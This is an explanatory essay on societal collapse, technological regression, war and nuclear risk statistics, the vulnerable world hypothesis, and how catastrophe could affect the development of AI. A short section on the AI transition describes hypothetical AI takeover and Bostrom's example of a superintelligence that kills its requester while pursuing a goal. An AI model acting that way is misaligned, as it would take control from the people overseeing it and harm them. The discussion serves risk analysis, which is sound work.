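# Human self-destruction, technological regression and the future of AI

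## What collapse, regression and setback mean, and how they connect to AI

Societal collapse is a large, fairly rapid and lasting loss of a society's political, economic and social complexity, often with a fall in population. Historians and archaeologists have studied it mostly in ancient societies such as Rome, the Maya cities and Bronze Age Greece. Since the build-up of nuclear arsenals, a smaller group of philosophers and scientists has asked whether industrial civilisation could also collapse, and whether people would cause it themselves through war or engineered disease.

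Collapse or technological regression would affect artificial intelligence because AI depends on so much other technology. Training and running a large AI system takes advanced chips, steady electric power and many people with rare skills. A society that lost these could not build such systems or keep using the ones it had. AI may also make a catastrophe more or less likely.

### What counts as a collapse

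In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) treats collapse as a political process and defines it as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means roughly how many specialised parts a society has and how closely a centre coordinates them, so signs of collapse include fewer ranks and occupations, weaker central control, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the end of the Carolingian Empire, Charlemagne's realm in western Europe, which he regards as a failed attempt at an empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and he classes anything slower or milder as weakness and decline. Rome, his prime example, fits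 this limit only loosely, since by his dates about eighty years passed between the permanent division of the empire in 395 and the fall of the last western emperor in 476.

The geographer Jared Diamond chose a wider definition for his popular book, and RealKM's *Collapse*, an online extract, gives his reasons. He defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. He does not require that everyone die, since that would exclude most of the cases scholars recognise. He also excludes the American downturn of 2008 and the fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846 to 1851, which he regards as temporary.

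If a disease killed half the people of a country and the population stayed low for a century, but the government, courts and markets carried on, that would be a collapse by Diamond's definition but not by Tainter's, which requires a loss of complexity. For AI, losing complexity is probably a more direct threat than losing population, because making a modern chip depends on many specialised firms in several countries working to one another's standards. Population still matters, since a much smaller society can spare fewer people for specialised work.

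A state can collapse without its people losing what they know. When the Western Chou dynasty fell in 771 BC, China broke up into rival states that fought for some five centuries, yet Tainter credits that period with major works of philosophy and science and many technical advances. In Greece, by contrast, palace after palace fell after about 1200 BC, writing disappeared, metalwork became simpler, and the number of occupied settlements dropped from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh. Estimates of the population loss range from 75 to 90 percent. Greece went through both collapse and technological regression, the loss of techniques that a society could once use. Regression can also happen without collapse, when a craft dies out in a society that otherwise carries on.

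Guy D. Middleton, who has surveyed the archaeology, warns that accounts of collapse have built up misleading myths and left out how resilient ancient communities were. So it is worth asking exactly what was lost in any past case, whether a dynasty, a city, a script, or most of the people.

Collapses also differ in extent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that every collapse in history has been local. Individual societies failed, but other advanced societies survived and continued from where the failed ones had left off. The Greeks regained writing by adapting the alphabet of a neighbouring people, the Phoenicians. A global collapse would strike nearly the whole world at once and leave no such neighbours. The EA Forum, a discussion site where many researchers on existential risk publish, uses the term "civilizational collapse" only for this worldwide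 kind. It has no precedent, so conclusions about it drawn from Rome or Mycenae are extrapolations.

The philosopher William MacAskill introduced another term, "catastrophic setback", which measures damage by technology instead of by institutions. It means a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. A setback of exactly a century from today would leave people with cars, radio and electric light but no electronic computers.

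### When a catastrophe is existential

None of these events need end humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom counts a conventional world war, though horrible, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He would say the same of a worldwide dark age that passed.

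An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it similarly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, he distinguishes three main types: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and inescapable dystopia.

Bostrom has written twice about whether people might survive a collapse and never rebuild, with a somewhat different emphasis each time. In 2002 he used the word "crunch" for any future in which human life continues but never develops much beyond its present condition. He thought a collapse might lead to a crunch because earlier generations have already dug up the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach, although surviving records of modern technology would help people rebuild. He judged a crunch much less probable than sudden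 extinction. By 2009 he found it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. He also argued that extinction is harder to bring about than it looks. For example, a disease that killed everyone it infected could spare groups that quarantined themselves in time, even if 95 percent of the world's people died.

If that is right, most global collapses would be recoverable and so would not count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's classification. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this literature, objects that Bostrom's threshold is needlessly high and relegates planetary violence to a lesser category. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues separately against treating existential risk as the only priority. That focus would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively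 worthless, but the essay disputes that they divide so sharply. Under both objections, recoverable disasters could matter a great deal. They could also matter within Bostrom's own framework, because a recoverable disaster may change the chance of a later existential one.

### Four patterns for the long run

Bostrom groups the possible futures of humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

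Extinction is the only pattern that cannot be reversed. Humanity could go extinct by dying out or by changing so much that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses the word mainly to mean dying out.

Recurrent collapse is a cycle in which civilisation falls, recovers and falls again. Bostrom thinks such a cycle is unlikely to continue indefinitely, because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. It would also have to leave no civilisation a realistic chance of counteracting it, since otherwise one would eventually break the cycle. The cycle also becomes less likely to continue as the rounds add up. If each round has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or a lasting escape, the chance that the cycle is still running after twenty rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Bostrom allows one exception, in which the chance of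 breaking out shrinks towards zero fast enough for the pattern to persist.

On a plateau, technology levels off and stays there. Bostrom considers several explanations and finds each weak. Physical law does not seem to rule out much more advanced technology, and difficulty alone would only slow development. A decision to give up further development would have to bind every country and last for tens of thousands of years. He concedes that a plateau is more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, since a very stable regime with strong surveillance powers might choose to keep things as they are.

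He uses "posthumanity" to mean a condition radically unlike the present one. Any one of several changes would qualify, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or the near-disappearance of psychological suffering. It doesn't require changes to human biology. A posthuman condition could be good or bad, and advanced AI is among the most likely ways to reach it.

### The AI transition and the time of perils

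Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at it. The AI transition is the period in which a society builds AGI and then superintelligence and either keeps or loses control of them. The transition might be short if, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965, a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design even better ones. As Bostrom observes, sceptics can reply that the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain may take more intelligence than the last one added.

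Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2002, Bostrom gave an early example of failure in which a superintelligence, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. In an AI takeover, AI systems take control from humanity against its will. Unlike most of the disasters above, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe without any collapse of technology.

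Many writers on the subject think the danger is concentrated in a limited period of history, the "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe from doing so. This is a hypothesis, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities treats it as one. Bostrom lists several arguments in its favour. A civilisation that had survived the creation of superintelligence could rely on superintelligent planning afterwards. Self-sustaining colonies in space would make it less likely that a single disaster could destroy everyone. And if most of the revolutionary technologies arrive within a few centuries, any that were going to cause an existential disaster would have done so by the end of that period.

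David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, across a range of assumptions, high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose the risk is permanently one in five per century. People who get through this century can then expect only about four more centuries on average, which limits the value of their survival. If the risk instead drops to one in a thousand per century once the dangerous period ends, the average is about a thousand centuries. The enormous value that some writers place on surviving the present period therefore depends on the belief that safety lies beyond it. That belief is harder to defend if a setback could return humanity to the dangerous period.

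### From catastrophe to AI, one question at a time

Several steps connect a human-made disaster to a changed future for AI, and people who agree about one step often disagree about the next.

1. Does a global catastrophe happen?
2. Does it break industrial society, or only damage it?
3. Does the society that remains lose technology, and how much?
4. Do the survivors or their descendants regain it, and how long does that take?
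5. What happens when they build AI afterwards?

The probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a global catastrophe has a one in five chance of happening in some period, a one in four chance of breaking industrial society if it happens, and that a broken society has a one in two chance of losing much of its technology. The chance of reaching the fourth question is then one in 40. Doubling any of the three figures doubles the result, so a confident estimate of one is of little use if another is a guess. Nor can anyone estimate the steps separately, because a war violent enough to wreck industry everywhere would also kill more of the people who know how to run it.

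Sabin Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, questions whether a solar flare, an asteroid impact or a series of volcanic eruptions would cross the threshold for global collapse. He locates the danger more in the fragility of the systems that people depend on than in the size of the disaster. His examples are all natural hazards, so his doubts apply only partly to war, where an attacker can deliberately target the fragile parts.

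The answers also depend on when the catastrophe comes. If it comes before the AI transition, it mainly delays AI. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, a collapse followed by recovery changes when AI arrives, and perhaps who builds it and under what institutions, but AI still arrives. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. He also grants that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or be replaced by a slow trickle of inventions. The delay could then be very long.

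AI may cause a catastrophe during the transition. Governments that expect a rival to gain a decisive lead from superintelligence may decide to fight while they still can. Bostrom described this kind of pressure in 2002 when writing about molecular nanotechnology, which he thought might give two evenly matched rivals a strong incentive to strike first. The same reasoning applies to AI if the lead really would be decisive. A failed AI takeover could also be catastrophic, since people might defeat the AI systems but lose their power grids or a number of their cities in the process.

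After building superintelligence and keeping control of it, people could still lose the machines and the knowledge of how to align them in a catastrophe. Their descendants would then have to go through the transition to superintelligence again, with a further chance of failure that MacAskill calls Sisyphus risk. The hundred-year line in his definition of a setback is only a rough guide here, because the effect of a setback depends on how long ago the transition ended. A ten-year setback could take aligned superintelligence from a society that finished its transition five years ago, while a society that finished two centuries ago could lose a century of progress and still have it.

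## How likely people are to cause a global catastrophe

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks humanity will most likely destroy itself. Parr (2025), in *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, quotes him as "pessimistic about the future" but "optimistic about people". These views are consistent if most people are peaceable and a small number do the damage. Other researchers blame traits that nearly everyone shares, or situations in which reasonable people feel forced to fight. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a trait that evolved over thousands of generations will hardly change by 2100, while governments can change who controls weapons and how much rivals have to fear from each other.

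### Why people kill on a large scale

The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, an emotional response to a threat, from proactive aggression, which is planned and meant to gain something. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, Wrangham (2017) argues that humans, like chimpanzees but unlike bonobos, are strongly inclined to proactive aggression, but that they are much less inclined than chimpanzees to reactive aggression. He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the same brain regions produce both types through different wiring, so natural selection can strengthen one while weakening the other. Breeders have done this with rats.

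*Why are humans so kind, yet so cruel?* in The Christian Science Monitor summarises Wrangham's explanation for this combination, the "execution hypothesis". The hypothesis is that, over several thousand generations, organised groups of men killed the hot-tempered men among them. This made people calmer, but it also favoured those who could plan a killing together. Wrangham therefore considers the old quarrel about human nature misconceived, because Hobbes, who stressed human selfishness, and Rousseau, who thought people naturally gentle, were each partly right.

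Modern war is mostly planned violence. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* describes it as violence that political and military organisations coordinate to reach their aims. That strangers can share a crowded train without fighting is therefore little reassurance about nuclear war. But evolution cannot explain why the years from 1914 to 1945 were so much bloodier than the decades on either side, since human nature was the same throughout.

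In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) draws on a database of the lifespans of more than 440 societies over 5,000 years. He compares history to organised crime, in which small groups seize control by force and everyone else suffers for it. If he is right, the danger comes less from the average person than from the few who command armies. A largely favourable review in Peace Magazine, also titled *Goliath's Curse*, notes that critics accuse him of exaggerating the dark side of governments. His account also leaves unclear why a selfish ruling class would risk nuclear war, when it has as much to lose as anyone, and probably more.

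Coordination failure is one answer to that puzzle, because it can produce a war that neither side wants. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe imagine two powers, each able to destroy the other before it can respond. One may attack only because it fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to attack.

Suppose a country would lose 20 cities if it struck first, because a few enemy missiles would survive, and 100 cities if its rival struck first. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 cities multiplied by the chance of an attack, so striking first looks better once it puts that chance above 20 percent. The rival makes the same calculation, and each knows that the other is making it, so a false rumour could push both past the threshold. If both countries had submarines that would survive any attack, and striking first therefore meant losing 95 cities, the threshold would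 rise to 95 percent. Many political scientists think that secure forces of this kind, which both superpowers had by the mid-1960s, help explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war.

Fear is probably the most useful of these explanations for war between nuclear states. It does not require anyone to want a disaster, and it explains why a technical advance, such as a better way to track submarines, could make war more likely. It does not explain a cult that wants mass death. More than one explanation can apply at once, since frightened leaders still need a population capable of organised killing.

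### Whether war is declining

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for optimism in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argues that violence has declined over the centuries, and he compares wars by the share of the world's population they killed. This measure makes sense for judging how dangerous life was in a given century, but it also makes wars in the distant past, when fewer people were alive, look much larger than their death tolls alone would.

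Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, scale the deaths in past wars to the world population of 2015. Historians commonly put the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion, in eighth-century China, at 13 million, when the world had about 240 million people. Scaled up, that becomes 389 million deaths, against 228 million for the Second World War. But the 13 million comes partly from tax censuses, whose counts may have fallen because the tax collectors had gone, and Cirillo and Taleb think it could be ten times too high. A good part of the apparent decline in war deaths relative to population could rest on estimates like this.

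Other researchers count wars and deaths without adjusting for population. Most of them start from the work of the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who proposed that wars break out at random, at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Power laws are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but far less rare than in something like human height.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted such a curve to wars between states. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war reaches size x is

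(x / 7,061)^−0.53

Each time the threshold for battle deaths rises tenfold, the number of wars above it falls only to about 30 percent of what it was. Out of 1,000 wars that each kill more than 7,000 people in battle, roughly 295 would kill more than 70,000, 87 more than 700,000, 26 more than 7 million, and 8 more than 70 million. A handful of wars cause most of the deaths. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) illustrates this pattern, called a power law, with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

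With a distribution like this, a period without very deadly wars is weak evidence that they no longer happen. Someone who looked at only 20 of the 1,000 wars would have a 59 percent chance of finding none above 7 million deaths. If they found none, their estimate of the average death toll would be far too low.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) used this reasoning to test the "long peace", the relative scarcity of large wars since 1945. His data covered 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

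Clauset then simulated thousands of alternative histories. He kept the real starting dates and drew each war's size at random from the real list, so the underlying danger never changed. Of the simulated histories, 62 percent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11 percent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939. He found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. He told Nautilus that the range was 100 to 140 years, and that a model that included who fought and why might shorten it. If no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

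The rate of large wars halved after 1940, but 95 wars are too few for Clauset's test to tell whether that was luck or a real improvement. He says the conditions that produce wars may have changed, though not dramatically. He also accepts that there is substantial evidence that alliances, trade and other factors make peace more likely, but he points out that alliances can break up and economic ties can weaken. Another possibility is that Europe became safer while parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more violent, so the world total hardly changed. The data also stop in 2003, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

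Conclusions about the trend in war depend heavily on what researchers count. Clauset lists *Is War Disappearing?*, a 2013 conference paper by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, among the studies that reached opposite conclusions because they made different choices. Including civil wars would enlarge the sample but mix events with different causes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that civil wars can last far longer than wars between states, but very large ones are less common.

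Cirillo and Taleb studied a much longer period, using data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were about 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52 percent, so a gap that long is not evidence of a trend.

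They also found that the deaths on record probably understate the danger. The curve they fitted had such a heavy tail that the average death toll was infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. They therefore capped deaths at the world's population and recalculated the average. For conflicts above their main threshold, it was about twice the average on record. Because old death tolls are unreliable, they repeated the analysis 100,000 times, each time randomly leaving out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. The tail remained extremely heavy in more than 99 percent of the runs.

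*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes an earlier author who took nearly forty years of peace as a sign that war was becoming less frequent, though he acknowledged in the same sentence that hostilities had just begun again.

None of these figures is directly about global catastrophe. Clauset's model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one every 161 years. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people then alive. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 percent of the population is about 17 times the number of people killed in the Second World War. If Clauset's model held for wars that large, and civilian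 deaths rose in proportion to battle deaths, a war that deadly would happen roughly once in 700 years.

This number is very rough. It may be too high, since no war between states has come close to that size and the curve must eventually bend down because the population is finite. But Cirillo and Taleb point out that a modern war could spread anywhere, whereas a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia. Nearly all the wars in the data were also fought without nuclear weapons, so the risk could be higher than the data suggest.

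### What nuclear near-misses can show

The American and Soviet arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom writes that since the Cold War ended, opened archives and retired officers' testimony have revealed practices and incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war several times. For example, the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which protected them from a surprise attack but made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. In the best-known incident, in September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

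Historians disagree about how close any of these incidents came to war, and statistics cannot settle the question. About eighty years have passed since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. If the hazard rate for nuclear war (the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before) were 1 percent, the chance of eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or 45 percent. The record is therefore consistent with a risk of 1 percent a year, which adds up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear war over a century. It fits a risk of 0.1 percent a year even better. But it is strong evidence against a risk of 5 percent a year, which would give eighty years without nuclear war a chance of less than 2 percent.

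Near-misses are more common than nuclear wars, but it is hard to estimate the risk of war from them because nobody knows how likely each one was to escalate. If there were ten serious incidents and each had a 5 percent chance of ending in war, the overall risk was about 40 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the overall risk was about 1 percent. When an officer catches a false alarm, it may mean that the checks worked, or that a different officer on duty would have started a war. Governments also fix some faults after a scare, so incidents from the 1960s are a poor guide to present systems. The record is strong evidence that accidents and misjudgements could cause a nuclear war, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability.

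### The vulnerable world hypothesis

So far the danger has depended on a few governments. Bostrom asks what would happen if a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb became easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

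Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, and they have no reliable way to solve problems between themselves. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

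He sorts the possible black balls by how they would cause the damage.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people adopt it in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
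| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |

The history of nuclear testing makes Type 0 less far-fetched than it may look. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. In 1942, physicists on the bomb project had considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not.

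Type 1 shows most clearly how a human tendency can become more dangerous without changing. Bostrom calls people who would use such a weapon out of hatred, delusion or curiosity the "apocalyptic residual", and he finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Out of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. They do little global harm today because they cannot get the means. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them.

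Making people less violent would reduce the risk only a little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If one person with a weapon could cause a catastrophe, 4,000 willing users are about as dangerous as 8,000. Halving the number helps only in the narrow range of cases where a catastrophe would require nearly as many users as there are people willing to use the weapon.

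Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One objection is that researchers do not draw inventions blindly, since they often have some idea of what they are looking for and can work on defences first. Bostrom accepts this and adjusts the picture so that the balls have textures which hint at their colour. He still doubts that choosing research well would be enough, because a general solution would require near-total surveillance within countries and effective global governance. He acknowledges that both could have very bad consequences.

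In the darkest version of the easy bomb story, the destruction stops only when society has regressed so far that nobody can put a bomb together. This technological regression would protect the survivors only until people relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. The danger would then return, because they could build the bomb again.

### Sotos's calculation

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this kind of worry into a formula. He was trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, but the calculation applies to Earth as well. It uses two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or governments able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

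C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The exponent counts every chance that anyone has had to end it. Ten actors over a hundred years make a thousand chances, and civilisation has to survive them all. Setting C(y) to one half gives the median survival time, which for small P is close to

0.7 / (E × P)

In one of Sotos's cases, a million people (E) can each end civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance per year (P) of doing it, which Sotos calls optimistic. E × P is then 0.001, and the median survival time is about 700 years.

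For nuclear weapons he sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median to be 1,000 years, each leader must have no more than a 0.035 percent chance per year of starting the final war. If a thousand people had the means to start it, each with the same P, the median would fall to two years.

To find a realistic E in biology, Sotos searched eight years of articles on genetic techniques in PubMed, a database of medical research. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He argues that a new technique could spread quickly among people who already have the laboratory skills, though he does not suggest that everyone he counted could build a weapon capable of ending civilisation. AI could also widen the group. By Sotos's figures, a median time of 600 years shrinks to about 190 if E grows by 1 percent a year.

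The formula is correct, but its result depends heavily on P, which nobody has measured, so the values used here are guesses. Suppose that one in a million of Sotos's million specialists belonged to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and that such a person would act about once in ten years. P would then be one in ten million, and the median would fall from 700 years to seven.

The model also assumes that a weapon never fails once used, although real attackers make mistakes. It leaves out near-disasters, which might frighten governments into tighter controls. It accounts for defences only through E, which excludes actors whose weapons others can block. Sotos argues that defenders would struggle to keep up because they must identify an attack, then make and distribute a remedy, before a disease takes hold. That is plausible for a fast-spreading virus, but it is a judgement about biology that the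 formula cannot test.

He also claims that variation in P would make the risk greater than he calculates. This is right for variation among people, since one fanatic with a high chance of acting can add more risk than a million harmless colleagues. But uncertainty about the average P raises the estimated chance of survival. If the true P for the same million people is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion, the average is still one in a billion, but the chance of surviving 700 years is about 62 percent instead of 50, because in half of the cases there is no danger. An estimate of the chance of survival that uses a single best guess for P will therefore tend to be too low.

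### Why failed predictions of doom count for less than they seem to

People have predicted technological disaster many times and been wrong. In 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Readers may reasonably ask why they should take the latest warnings more seriously.

The usual reply is that if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Every generation that looks back will therefore find that all such predictions have failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous. Bostrom makes a related point when he says that humanity has so far avoided a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, through luck rather than careful policy.

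The reply is much stronger for extinction than for other disasters. After a nuclear war that killed a third of humanity, billions of people would still be alive to say that Snow had been right. The absence of such a war is therefore modest evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought it equally likely that the yearly risk of nuclear war was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. After eighty years without one, they should think there is about a one in three chance that the risk is 1 percent. Snow was plainly wrong to be certain, but the record is still consistent with a risk of 1 percent a year.

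Survivors can also learn from smaller disasters. If many people had both the skill and the wish to cause a global pandemic, some would probably have tried and fallen short, perhaps killing thousands or millions. No biological attack by a small group has come close to that toll. This suggests that E × P for such weapons has been low so far, but it does not show how long that will last if the skills keep spreading.

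## Explanations of why past societies collapsed

A disaster that ruins one society may leave its neighbour standing. *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) gives the example of Sassanid Persia, which thrived at times when farming was declining in the neighbouring Roman Empire. Most theories therefore explain collapse by a weakness that existed before the final shock. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) cites a list of about 210 explanations for the fall of Rome alone. Much of the modern debate concerns five explanations: the rising cost of complexity, surplus elites, environmental damage, broken trade networks, and inequality.

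### The rising cost of complexity

Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, raise armies, keep records and write rules, all of which require food, labour and money. People tend to start with the solutions that achieve the most for the resources they use, so later ones achieve less with the same resources. Eventually the society uses so much to maintain itself that it has no reserves left, and it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

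Conquest brought Rome treasure, but once expansion slowed, the empire had to pay for its army and officials out of ordinary taxes. Between the first and third centuries AD, the emperors put less and less silver in their coins, which Tainter takes as a sign that costs had outgrown revenue. Bardi and colleagues object that Tainter never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain in his 1988 book. Coins with less silver could mean that the government was spending too much, that silver had become harder to mine, or both.

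*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) turns Tainter's argument into a simulation. The simulation starts with 400 families, all labourers, with random links between them. At each step a random shock, usually small, reduces what the labourers can produce. If output per family falls below what the society needs, one well-connected labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but any labourer linked to one becomes more productive.

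Suppose a society has 400 families, and any two have a 2 percent chance of being linked. The first administrator helps at least eight or so labourers, and the society loses one producer. By the time there are 100 administrators, about 260 of the 300 remaining labourers are linked to at least one. Appointing another still removes a producer, but on average helps fewer than one labourer who wasn't already getting help. Output falls, so the society appoints more administrators, and output falls again. The run ends when all 400 families are administrators and nobody produces anything.

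Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that collapse is built into this version, because administrators can never go back to work. They also tried a version in which families switched roles at random. If at least one family switched per step on average, the society usually survived for a very long time, though not always in comfort. In one run with about eight switches per step, administrators settled at slightly more than half of the population, and output settled at about half of what the society needed.

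The model shows that Tainter's conclusion follows if complexity brings diminishing returns and nobody can reduce it. Whether real societies can reduce it is a historical question. Tainter thinks they rarely do so by choice. He has described the Byzantine Empire as an exception because it simplified its army and administration after losing its richest provinces in the seventh century. Schunck and colleagues mention an earlier model in which the warrior class could not outgrow the food supply, and complex societies were less likely to collapse.

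Bardi and colleagues built a different model, in which natural resources feed an economy and the economy feeds a bureaucracy. If the resources cannot renew themselves, the bureaucracy grows and then declines along a curve much like Tainter's. Cutting back the bureaucracy does not restore prosperity in this model, so if Rome declined this way, a smaller government would have come too late to help.

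### Too many elites

Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, developed structural-demographic theory from the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In this theory, the trouble begins when the population grows faster than the supply of land and jobs. Wages fall and rents rise, which makes landowners richer and more numerous. Soon there are more ambitious, well-connected people than good positions for them. Meanwhile the government has more soldiers and office-holders to pay, but the poor cannot afford higher taxes and the rich resist them. Once the state is bankrupt, it cannot defend itself when disappointed members of the elite lead a discontented population against it. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, gives an example from dynastic China, where several rebellions were led by people who had failed the civil service examinations.

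The theory fits England before the civil war of 1642. The population had nearly doubled in a century, real wages had fallen, the gentry had multiplied, and Charles I was so short of money that he had to recall Parliament. But England came out of the war with its courts, markets and printing presses still working. The theory is better at explaining why governments break down than why a society would lose most of its complexity.

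*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulated part of this process across Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the model, farmers support a class of warriors, who receive 5 percent of what the land can sustain. Conquest kills some warriors but makes room for more. When strong rivals, mountains or long supply lines stop a state from expanding, its warriors keep multiplying. Once they reach 85 percent of the number that any one region can support, the state splits in two and a civil war begins.

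The model's basic growth rate is 1.35 percent a year, slowing as the land fills up. A warrior class at half its maximum would therefore reach the 85 percent mark in about 130 years if it gained no land and lost nobody in battle. This plausibly explains why a state might break up several generations after its last great conquest, even without an unusual disaster.

Bennett reports that the model accounts for much of the historical record, including the number of large states and how long they lasted. But he chose the timing and location of several advances in farming and warfare to improve the match, and he assumed the threshold for civil war. Crowding among the warriors also starts the civil wars in the model, so the model's success is not evidence for the part of Turchin's theory about state bankruptcy.

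### Environmental damage and the choices people make

Diamond's explanation in *Collapse: How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed* starts with damage to the land. People cut down forests or exhaust the soil, harvests shrink, and the society has less to fall back on when the climate changes, an enemy attacks or a trading partner disappears. The fifth factor is how the society responds to these problems, which he thinks often decides the outcome.

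Diamond's account fits the Norse settlements in Greenland, which lasted from about 985 until the fifteenth century. The settlers stripped the thin turf and scarce woodland, the climate grew colder, and fewer ships came from Norway. Diamond argues that they might have survived if they had learned more from the Inuit instead of clinging to European ways, but it is easy to find a fatal choice once the outcome is known. Chemical analysis of their bones also shows that they came to eat far more seal and other seafood, so they adapted more than he suggests.

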